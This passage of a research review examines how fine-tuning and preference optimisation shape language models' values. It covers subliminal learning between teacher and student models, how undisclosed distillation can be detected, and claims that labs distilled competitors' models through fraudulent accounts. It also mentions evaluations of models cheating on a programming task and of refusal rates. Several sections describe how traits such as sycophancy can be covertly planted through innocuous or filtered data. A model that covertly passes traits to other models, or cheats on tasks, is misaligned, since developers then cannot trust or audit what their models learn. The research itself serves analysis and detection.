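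However, much of the neutrality may consist of refusals. GPT-4o labeled answers neutral if they avoided the question, and 62% of a sample of WildChat's neutral examples were refusals or near-refusals, probably because GPT-3.5 wrote many of them. The 0.38 figure may therefore overstate the change in opinion.

Drift time is meaningful only when the drift magnitude is large. If a stance barely moves, even the first checkpoint may fall within the confidence interval of the extreme, so the drift time will be short even though nothing happened early. A noisier test also shortens the drift time because its confidence intervals are wider.

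### Why ordinary preference data changed little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, the preference datasets from the politeness experiment. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. They report that the stances from SFT changed little.

Some changes were still sizeable. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised support for action by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration from training on Alpaca, which the researchers count as a clear effect of SFT. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13.

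They argue that this happens because the two answers in a typical pair express similar values. Suppose both answers to a question about immigration are neutral, and the preferred one is better organized. Training on this pair teaches the model to organize its answers better without training it to change its stance. Bhatia and colleagues measured the distance between the stances of the two answers and found that it was very small for most pairs in both datasets.

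This doesn't hold for all preference data. Olmo 3's preference training noticeably reduced refusals, as described earlier. Researchers should measure how much the values expressed in the paired responses differ before assuming that a preference dataset won't change a model's values.

SFT also outweighs later stages in commercial models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The two versions of each model scored similarly on tests of refusals, alignment dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. Despite the title, the researchers credit pretraining and SFT together, because the experiment removed only the later stages.

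Knowing that a trait comes from SFT doesn't reveal which examples taught it. According to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, removing the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. Similarly, searching for examples that state an opinion could miss the ones that taught it.

### Preference pairs that differ in values

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created pairs with a large difference in values. For 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. The researchers trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the results on immigration for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat:

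| Method | Change in support when training favours support | Change in opposition when training favours opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |

Preference optimization can therefore change a model's values considerably if the paired answers express different values. These figures show what the methods can do with unusually one-sided synthetic answers rather than their typical effect.

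The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute them to the algorithms, but they ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times as high as the one for PPO and SimPO, which may explain some of DPO's larger effect.

The results also depend on the earlier SFT data. PPO increased opposition to immigration by only 0.08 after SFT on WildChat but by 0.37 after SFT on Alpaca, where it moved the model more than DPO did. This contradicts the paper's general conclusion that PPO preserves the values learned in SFT. However, the Alpaca figures need checking because the paper reports identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen on all 11 topics, presumably because one set was copied by mistake.

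The effect of DPO also differed between the two models. After SFT on WildChat, DPO with opposing answers preferred raised opposition by an average of 0.49 across the 11 topics in Llama, but only 0.23 in Qwen. With supporting answers preferred, support rose by similar averages, 0.42 in Llama and 0.44 in Qwen. Both models had the same SFT and preference data, so the gap on opposition must come from the base models, which also differ slightly in size, or from seed noise.

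**Real answers that differ in one value.** In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) searched four existing preference datasets for pairs in which only one answer expressed a target value, such as honesty or curiosity, and trained models with DPO to prefer that answer. Averaged over 15 values, this training raised the share of answers expressing the target value by 3.5 to 8.9 percentage points in base models, but by only 1.1 to 1.7 points in models that had already been through SFT or full post-training.

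This fits the idea that SFT makes values harder for preference data to change. But the researchers trained only a very small set of added weights, and the base models may have improved partly by simply learning to give proper answers.

The experiment also shows that it is hard to change only one value. Models trained towards creativity often expressed innovation as well, and models trained towards justice expressed fairness. Studies should report the whole value profile, because measuring only the target value would miss these side effects.

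### Varying the mixture of opinions

Popular datasets differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how a model responds to the balance of opinions in its training data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* controls that balance directly. The researchers took questions from US opinion surveys where the most common answer differs between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then made 11 training mixtures with the same prompts and number of examples, varying the share of examples that favoured the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

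The study used three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and three pairs of groups, defined by party, education and religion. Every model went through SFT first, and some then went through DPO, GRPO, or both in either order, giving five training sequences. The earlier stages in each sequence used a balanced mixture, so only the data in the last stage varied.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's answers with one another. In this experiment, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt. The researchers drew one group's answer as the target, with a probability set by the mixture, and rewarded the answers that matched it. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage:

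$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers give the same option, they get nearly the same reward and the model learns almost nothing from the prompt.

The study uses two scores. *Agreement* is the share of the model's matching answers that match the first group:

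$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here $p$ is the first group's share of the training examples, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's most common answer. *Amplification* is the amount by which the model exaggerates the imbalance in its training data:

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

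For example, one Llama model was trained with SFT on data in which 60% of the answers were Democratic. It then gave the Democratic answer on about 72% of the test questions, so its amplification was about 72 − 60 = 12 percentage points.

The researchers trained on 25 rewordings of each of half the questions and kept the other half out of training. The following table averages their published amplification scores, in percentage points, over the three base models and three pairs of groups:

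| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in 44 of the 45 combinations of base model, groups and training sequence. The training sequence mattered more than the base model, with averages ranging from 4.4 to 16.5 points across sequences but only from 9.5 (Qwen) to 12.9 (Llama) across base models. Changing the seed typically changed agreement by one to eight points, so the difference between SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO is too small to interpret.

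Amplification persisted when the researchers diluted the opinion data with five times as many academic questions, and it was stronger on average when they trained all of a model's weights. It largely disappeared when models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

On questions not covered in training, the models still moved towards the group that the training data favoured, but by less than expected from the mixture, so amplification was negative. They moved most between mixtures of 30% and 70%, and more extreme mixtures had little further effect.

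This result may have a simpler explanation than the models learning a group's general outlook. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too. The models had evidently learned partly to prefer high or low option numbers, and that preference would carry over to new questions even if they had learned nothing about the group's values. Reversing the options in half of the training examples would prevent the models from learning this preference.

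### Why DPO exaggerates a mixture and SFT may not

The amplification scores count only a model's most likely answer to each question, so they don't show whether the model has exaggerated the mixture it was trained on. SFT's loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data. If 60% of the examples for a question give the Democratic answer, a model that minimizes this loss gives that answer a probability of 0.6. Because that is its most likely answer, the model scores as fully Democratic on the question even though it has matched the mixture exactly.

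The researchers repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and still found amplification, but less of it. The drop was largest for models that had only been through SFT. But this second score has a similar problem because it compares each model with how the two groups answered. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans choose an option, a model that gives it a probability of 0.6 matches the Democrats perfectly and again scores as fully Democratic. Sampling many answers from the model and counting them would be a fairer test.

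DPO does exaggerate the mixture in the probabilities themselves. Its loss is smallest when

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two groups' answers, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model before DPO, and $p$ is the share of pairs that favour $y_1$. In DPO, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, the opposite of its effect in the earlier formula for reward-based training. The study used $\beta = 0.1$. With $p = 0.6$, the last term is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so a model that initially gave both answers equally often would end up giving the Democratic answer 98% of the time. Real training moves in this direction but stops before this point.

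The formula also explains why the choice of $\beta$ matters so much, since a smaller $\beta$ lets a model move further from its starting point. When Arora and colleagues combined training with a prompt asking for honesty, it appeared in 59% of answers with $\beta = 0.01$, 25% with 0.1 and 16% with 0.9. Both the formula and these results contradict Bhatia and colleagues' statement that a smaller $\beta$ keeps a model closer to its starting point.

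### Removing a preference the model has already learned

In addition to the mixture experiments, the researchers tested whether further training could cancel an existing preference. They used SFT to create 11 versions of Llama, ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and trained each version again on all 11 mixtures.

Whatever the model's starting preference, a second round of SFT on a mixture between 40% and 60% brought the model back to equal agreement with both groups. DPO left more of the original preference in place, and DPO on a balanced mixture barely changed it.

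The DPO formula predicts this result. When $p = 0.5$, the last term equals 1 and the model keeps its starting ratio. A model that starts out preferring the Democratic answer 99 to 1 would become neutral only if about 61% of the pairs favoured the Republican answer. SFT's ideal result depends only on the data, so the starting preference doesn't affect it.

After SFT, starting from a chat model instead of a base model changed agreement by an average of only two percentage points. The difference was larger after DPO and GRPO.

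Sequences that combined DPO and GRPO were the least able to cancel a preference. No mixture restored balance for 17 of the 33 starting models across the three bases when GRPO came last, or for 10 of the 33 when DPO came last. The sequence with GRPO last also amplified the mixture least, but because it preserved old preferences most often, this probably doesn't mean that it copies a mixture faithfully. DPO makes a model confident, so the model's eight answers to a prompt are often identical, which leaves GRPO little training signal.

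The comparison is not quite fair to the longer sequences. Their first two stages both used the original mixture, so the model had learned the preference twice before the researchers tried to remove it. Adding a second round of SFT on the original mixture to the shorter sequences would make the amounts of training more similar.

### Why some studies credit pretraining and others SFT

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT is the dominant driver of a model's values, while Itzhak and colleagues conclude from cross-tuning that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. The studies differ in several ways:

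| | Itzhak and colleagues | Bhatia and colleagues | *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Cognitive biases | Stances on public issues | Agreement with one of two groups |
| SFT data | General instructions | General instructions and conversations | Rewordings of survey questions |
| Weights trained | A small added set | All | Mostly a small added set |
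| Main comparison | Base model and SFT dataset | SFT and preference optimization | Opinion mixtures and training sequences |

Much of the conflict arises because the studies compare different things. Itzhak and colleagues ask whether the base model or the SFT dataset better explains the differences between models. Bhatia and colleagues ask whether SFT or preference optimization moves a model further, and they explicitly exclude pretraining. SFT can be the most important stage of post-training even if the base model has more influence than either stage.

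SFT can also change a model substantially in a direction that depends on its base. On Itzhak and colleagues' test of belief bias with valid arguments, the OLMo and T5 base models scored almost the same, at 0.04 and −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50, and the cross-tuned models kept the same signs with either dataset. Fine-tuning brought out the difference and the base model determined its direction, so it makes little sense to attribute the bias to only one stage.

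The result also depends on which traits are tested, because SFT data contain far more opinions than examples of anchoring. The scoring adds to the difference between traits. A general change in how a model answers cancels out of a bias score, which is the difference between two answers, but it still affects a stance score, as when the model starts refusing to answer.

The amount of relevant data probably matters more than the number of weights trained. The mixture experiments trained only a small set of added weights, as Itzhak and colleagues did, and still moved Llama's agreement with Democrats from 0.00 to 0.99. Their training data had thousands of examples about the test questions, while general-purpose datasets contain much less material on any one value.

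Findings on general-purpose SFT data still conflict. Bhatia and colleagues also crossed four base models with two SFT datasets. WildChat made both Llama and Qwen models neutral on immigration, while Alpaca made them more supportive, so stances seem to group by dataset. The biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured group by base model instead. These patterns can't both hold for every trait, and it is unclear which better describes moral priorities such as family versus career.

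The earlier studies of reward models and politeness found that differences in priorities between base models survived identical training. However, they used preference data, which often changes values less than SFT does, and their "base" models had already been through SFT. To test whether these differences also survive SFT, researchers could train the Llama and Gemma base models on both WildChat and Alpaca, then repeat the comparison of "freedom" and "love".

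## Training students on a teacher's outputs to see which values transfer

A student model fine-tuned on a teacher model's answers may learn more than is stated in them. For example, a teacher that puts family before work might leave traces of that priority even in its solutions to mathematics problems. To test this, researchers give teachers particular values and then train students on their outputs.

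### Opposed teachers and placebo teachers

The experiment has four steps:

1. Make two teachers from one base model by training them towards opposite sides of a single value, keeping the rest of their training the same.
2. Have both teachers answer the same neutral tasks, such as mathematics problems, and remove any answer that refers to the value.
3. Train one copy of a student model on each teacher's answers, with the same settings and random seed, and repeat with other seeds.
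4. Ask both students the value questions and subtract one score from the other.

Suppose a score of 1 means always putting family first and 0 means always putting work first. The student starts at 0.50. A copy trained on the family-first teacher's answers scores 0.60, and a copy trained on the work-first teacher's answers scores 0.56. Fine-tuning itself probably raised both scores, which would explain why even the work-first teacher's copy moved towards family. For instance, the students may have learned to choose option 1 more often, and option 1 may usually be the family option. Subtracting one copy's score from the other's removes this effect, because both copies saw the same tasks in the same format for the same number of steps. If the remaining gap of 0.04 exceeds the noise floor, it comes from the difference between the teachers.

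The gap between the two students' scores could come from either teacher or both. To find out, the researcher can add a *placebo teacher*, a third copy of the base model that gets similar fine-tuning on material unrelated to the value. If the placebo teacher's student scores 0.58, the other two teachers each moved their students by 0.02, in opposite directions. If it scores 0.56, only the family-first teacher had an effect.

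Subtracting one student's results from the other's also removes the effects of whatever their two teachers have in common, such as caution or politeness. The difference therefore does not measure how much one teacher would shift several companies' models in the same direction. Measuring that would require another student, trained on human-written answers to the same tasks.

### Passing on survey opinions through task answers

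The teachers in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* came from its experiments with opinion mixtures. For each pair of groups (by party, education or religion) and each of the five training sequences, the researchers chose two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that favoured opposite groups. The two party teachers trained with SFT alone had agreement scores with Democrats of 0.72 and 0.26.

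Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets. WinoGrande asks which of two numbered options completes a sentence, MMLU has four lettered options, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems with written solutions. The researchers then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo base models on each set of answers, which makes 135 pairs of students. The *preference gap* is the difference in agreement with the first group between the two students in a pair. The averages, in percentage points, were:

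| Model | Gap on questions covered in the teachers' opinion training | Gap on questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The average gap was positive for every student model, task dataset, pair of groups and training sequence, though individual pairs of students could still have had negative gaps. On the covered questions, the students acquired between 2% and 9% of the difference between their teachers.

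The OLMo students acquired at least as much as the Llama students. This is surprising because Llama 3.2 3B descends from Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers used to make the teachers. Being related to the teachers gave the Llama students no visible advantage, although the student models also differ in size and pretraining.

Qwen's gap is small enough to be noise. The researchers repeated the teachers' opinion training with other seeds but don't describe doing the same for the students. If changing the seed typically moves a student's score by 4 points, in the middle of the range they found for opinion training, the average over Qwen's 45 pairs has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The gaps for Llama and OLMo would be well above that.

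The students may also have learned to choose certain option numbers instead of learning an opinion. The teachers had partly learned to prefer high or low numbers, and this affected their task answers. The correct WinoGrande answer is "1" for 51% of the questions, but individual teachers answered "1" on between 13% and 95% of them. The two teachers in one religion pair differed by 65 percentage points. On 67% of the covered religion questions, the first group's usual answer has the higher number, so a student that had only learned to avoid "1" would appear to agree with that group.

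This may have inflated the results, because transfer was strongest from the religion teachers and from the training sequence that produced the 65-point difference. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since transfer also occurred with MMLU, where the teachers chose each letter about equally often, and with GSM8K, where they wrote out solutions. But a student might pick up a general preference for high numbers even from data without numbered options. The researchers could easily check for this by reversing the options when questioning the students, as they did with the opinion-trained models.

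The teachers were also poor at some tasks. They averaged 54% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, so their answers depended heavily on arbitrary leanings. Each answer on WinoGrande and MMLU was a single label, so two students' training data differed only where their teachers disagreed. Two strong teachers would mostly give the same correct label, leaving fewer differences to transfer to their students, although longer answers would still differ in wording.

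### Subliminal learning and the shared-initialization argument

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues named the transfer of a teacher's traits through unrelated data *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the filtered lists, and this student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. The effect also appeared with computer code and written-out reasoning.

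The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student were different models. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by GPT-4o barely changed its preferences. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation based on *shared initialization*, meaning that the teacher and student start from the same weights.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that learning to prefer owls changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. This slightly changes all of its outputs, including its numbers. For a given prompt, the change is about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how much each output depends on each weight. The student still has the weights $\theta_0$ and takes one training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

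$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt was about. If the teacher learned to prefer owls through a small gradient step, then a step in a similar direction also makes the student prefer owls more, or at least not less.

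A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates how a student can pick up a teacher's preference for owls by training on numbers the teacher generates. The numbers depend only on $a$, and the preference is $a + b$. The teacher and student start with the same weights. Training the teacher raises both weights by 0.1, so its preference rises by 0.2. The student can match the teacher's numbers by raising $a$ by 0.1, which also raises its preference by 0.1, half as much as the teacher's. In an unrelated model, the weight that controls the numbers may not affect the preference for owls, in which case copying the numbers would not change it.

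*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar derivation for a single training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the theorem guarantees the direction of the student's first update but not of later ones, when the student has moved away from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) follows small networks trained on images of handwritten digits through many updates and attributes their transfer to the two directions staying aligned during training.

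The theorem also doesn't cover models with different starting weights. It shows that shared starting weights are enough for some transfer under certain conditions, but it doesn't show that they are necessary.

### Transfer between models with different starting weights

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which properties a teacher and student must share for subliminal learning to occur. They used small base models from the Pythia, PolyPythia and DataDecide suites, which let them vary the starting weights, data order, pretraining corpus, size and architecture.

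PolyPythia includes three 160-million-parameter models that supposedly have different starting weights from the original Pythia model. Tang and colleagues compared the earliest checkpoints and found that the weights had been reset to the original's after the first step, so they first had to train two new models with different starting weights. Anyone using these three PolyPythia models to measure the effect of starting weights would have the same problem.

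Tang and colleagues trained each teacher to prefer an animal, using 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the dog". They then trained each student on 10,000 filtered number sequences. To test the student, they measured how likely it was to name the target animal when completing new sentences like those used to train the teacher. For each combination of teacher model, student model and training settings, they trained a control student on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had never learned the preference.

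| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia: different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |
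| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer still occurs between different models, but it is far weaker than between copies of one model. In Pythia, the median gain falls from 35.3 points to between 0.8 and 2.5 when the models differ in size, in architecture, or in both starting weights and data order. Even these small gains overstate transfer, because they exclude every run that failed to beat all the controls. But the untrained Pythia models gave the animals a probability of only about 0.1% to 2.6%, so a gain of one point can be a large relative increase.

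Sharing starting weights helped transfer in Pythia. In OLMo, transfer was stronger when the teacher and student were the same model, but sharing starting weights otherwise made no detectable difference. Pretraining on the same corpus did not significantly help either. Two companies' models would not need to be pretrained on similar web text for this kind of transfer to occur, although the effect in these experiments was small.

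Tang and colleagues tried many training settings, and most produced no clear transfer between different models. An average or median over all the runs would mostly reflect these failures. To detect weak transfer, they used an *exceedance test*, which is based on the top end of the results. For each teacher–student pair, they found the highest score among the controls and counted the students that beat it.

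When both starting weights and data order differed, each pair had 56 controls for each animal. If the teacher's numbers had no effect, a student would beat all 56 about 1.8% of the time (1 in 57), but 5,010 of 26,879 students (19%) did. Tang and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which runs counted as controls to find out how many students could beat every control by chance. In 95% of the shuffles, no more than 586 did.

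The test shows that transfer occurs under some of the settings tried, but not that it would occur under a developer's settings. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required training for so long that the student's general language ability suffered. Failing to find transfer is also weak evidence, because the settings may have been poor. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) reports that students can learn the preference whether training adds few or many weights, as long as the learning rate is right and there is enough data.

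The result can also depend on which model is the teacher. Tang and colleagues found pairs in which one model easily passed on a preference as the teacher but acquired little as the student. Researchers who find no transfer in one direction should therefore also test the other.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Students can also learn from the probabilities a teacher assigns to every possible next token, as the small Gemma 2 models did in pretraining. Tang and colleagues tested this by having students continue ordinary web text while a teacher scored each possible token. They removed any continuation that mentioned an animal and trained control students on placebo teachers.

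Transfer was much more consistent than with numbers. In one set of experiments, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including models of different sizes and families. In Pythia models of the same size, students of unrelated teachers gained about as much as students that shared their teacher's base model.

Much of this transfer happens because the teacher gives the word "bear" a higher probability than an unbiased model would, even when the text doesn't mention bears, and the student learns to do the same. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training loss, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained between two Pythia models of different sizes.

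The same could happen with "family" or "freedom", so filtering the text might not stop values from transferring. This matters most for models that a developer distils from its own larger ones. A company that copies a competitor's model usually sees only its text, so the results with number sequences are the closer comparison for that case.

A teacher's value score doesn't fully predict what it passes on to its students. Tang and colleagues taught some teachers to prefer bears using documents that mentioned bears near the start, and others using documents that mentioned them near the end. Both groups were about equally biased, but the teachers trained on early mentions passed on much less of the preference.

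### Why transfer is weaker between different models

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain the transfer of preferences from teacher to student with a *steering vector*, a fixed direction that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's activations. They found that instructing a teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in roughly one direction, and that training a student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference, and removing the direction from the teacher before it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

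A vector that represents "owl" can also change the numbers a model writes in ways unrelated to owls, and these side effects differ between models. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model with its own vector helped it predict number lists it had written under the corresponding instruction. But steering OLMo with its own vector made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists for the same trait. A student from another model family may therefore be unable to connect the pattern in the numbers with the preference behind it.

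The account is incomplete. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that students imitated a steering vector only when the researchers had biased the teacher with one. When they had used an instruction instead, the student still acquired the preference but did not show the same shift. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with plain gradient descent and with full fine-tuning, neither of which had worked for Blank and colleagues.

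But Hadley and Gultepe did find evidence that accidental features of a model carry the preference. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. This made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If meaningful associations between numbers and animals had carried the preference, the noise should have weakened transfer.

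### Transfer through ordinary text

Companies train models on explanations and advice more often than on random numbers, and such text can pass a preference to more kinds of models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that students trained on a teacher's ordinary answers picked up its preference even when the answers had been filtered and the teacher came from a different model family. Students trained on clean data showed almost none of the preference.

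Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an explanation that doesn't require teacher and student to be related. They approximate the probability of a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ under a system instruction $s$ as

$$\log \Pr(r \mid p, s) \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\, \phi(s)\rangle$$

Here $\psi$ turns the prompt and response into one vector, $\phi$ turns the instruction into another, and the brackets mean their dot product. An example is positively correlated with a trait if an instruction to show that trait would make the response more likely. Most examples have a small positive or negative correlation with any given trait, even if they have nothing to do with it.

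A small correlation can add up over many examples. Suppose 10,000 examples are vectors of length 1, each with a component of only 0.01 in the direction of a trait. If their other components point in random directions, those mostly cancel and sum to a vector of length about 100. The components along the trait all point the same way, so they also sum to a length of 100. No single example looks suspicious, but the trait's component of the total is about as large as everything else combined.

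Aden-Ali and colleagues used this idea to select pairs from existing preference datasets. In one case, the dataset contained no Spanish, but a student trained on the selected pairs replied in Spanish. The effects transferred between model families, perhaps because different models largely agree on which responses fit a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeated the method with traits such as sycophancy. Every student showed more of the target trait than a student trained on a random subset of the same data.

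This means a model could pass on its values by choosing between answers it did not write. GPT-4.1 made such choices for part of Olmo 3's preference set. However, Aden-Ali and colleagues selected pairs to produce a trait, and a judge that chooses the more helpful answer would probably have a much weaker effect. To measure that effect, researchers could have two judges with opposed values rate the same pairs, then train a student on each judge's ratings.

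### Measuring more than the intended value

Training on a teacher's outputs can change a student's other values more than the one the researcher is studying. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) used teachers that each had one of 30 preferences, such as for a particular colour or city. They measured how training on each teacher's outputs changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30 preferred answers. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

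The gains were largest among similar answers, so random drift alone does not explain them. In a study of values, a teacher trained to favour tradition might mainly make its student favour security. Asking only about tradition would then give a misleading null result, which is another reason to compare whole value profiles. Comparing many values makes it more likely that at least one changes by chance, so the analysis has to account for this.

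### From possible transfer to actual similarity

These experiments establish that a teacher's preferences can reach a student through data that seem unrelated to them. They don't show how much of the similarity between companies' models arose this way. A rough calculation shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose two unrelated students each move a fraction $t$ of the way towards the same teacher. If all three value vectors start with length 1 and at right angles to one another, the students' cosine similarity becomes

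$$\frac{t^2}{(1-t)^2+t^2}$$

The OLMo students acquired about 9% of the difference between their teachers on the covered questions. At that level ($t = 0.09$), distillation alone would produce a similarity of only 0.01. It would have to move each student about 91% of the way to the teacher to produce a similarity of 0.99.

Real distillation may have a larger effect than training on neutral tasks does. A developer may use far more than 5,000 answers, and if some of them give advice about marriage or work, the student can learn the teacher's values by imitating that advice. Later post-training could strengthen or remove what the student learned. Researchers could measure these effects by training students on increasing amounts of neutral answers, everyday advice, or both, then giving them all the same post-training.

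To apply even a precise estimate of this effect to a real model, researchers would need to know how much of each teacher's output is in the model's training data. Developers seldom publish that figure, and some may not know it.

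## Detecting distillation that developers have not disclosed

Models from different companies aren't independent if one was trained on another's answers or both were trained on a third's, though researchers who compare them usually assume they are. Suppose three companies' assistants all recommend putting family before a promotion. If two of them were trained on advice that the third generated, their agreement should count as one observation, not three, and it isn't evidence that web text or human-written instructions lead to that recommendation.

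### Fine-tuning sets that models wrote

Some distillation is public but easy to overlook, because researchers refer to the training data by the name of the dataset, not the model that wrote it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in WildChat, and an earlier OpenAI model wrote those in Alpaca. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the original Alpaca model as an example of distillation.

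The neutral stance on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues' models learned from WildChat may have come from GPT-3.5's caution, which would make it an effect of distillation as well as of SFT. Alpaca's answers also came from an OpenAI model, but they moved the same base models towards supporting immigration, so answers from one company's models don't always teach the same values.

To test whether a student model's neutrality comes from WildChat's prompts or from the GPT models that answered them, a researcher could keep the prompts and have other models and some people write new answers. If students become neutral only when trained on the original answers, the neutrality came from the GPT models. If they become neutral when trained on any of the sets of answers, the cause is either the prompts or a caution shared by all the models and people who wrote the answers.

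The Allen Institute's models have several such teachers. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* that OLMo 2's fine-tuning data include answers from GPT-4o. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that a training script for Olmo 3 names preference datasets built with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The Olmo 3 paper describes these datasets only in general terms. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote some of the answers in Olmo 3's preference data and judged answers during reinforcement learning. Even the RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, were built from a checkpoint trained on code that a Qwen model had rewritten.

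Two developers who choose different datasets can therefore still share a teacher. In the graph that Adhikesaven and colleagues built from four open releases, Qwen models contributed directly to 167 later models and datasets, Llama models to 157, DeepSeek models to 81 and GPT-4 models to 65. Of the links they verified, 350 were operations on training data, such as writing or filtering it, and only 28 were inherited weights. A family tree that records only base models would miss most of these links.

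### What developers say about copying

The public record leaves out any distillation that a developer keeps secret, and several companies have accused others of this. In February 2026, Anthropic stated in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

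Later accusations involve larger numbers. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. WDEZ, a US radio station, reported that Anthropic described attacks from seven China-based labs in that period. Tom's Hardware, in *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, puts the number of queries for Alibaba at 151 million.

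The accusations come from competitors, and some people dispute them. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote a former SenseTime research director who calls the claims an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and points out that distillation is common across the industry. Their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, appeared in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

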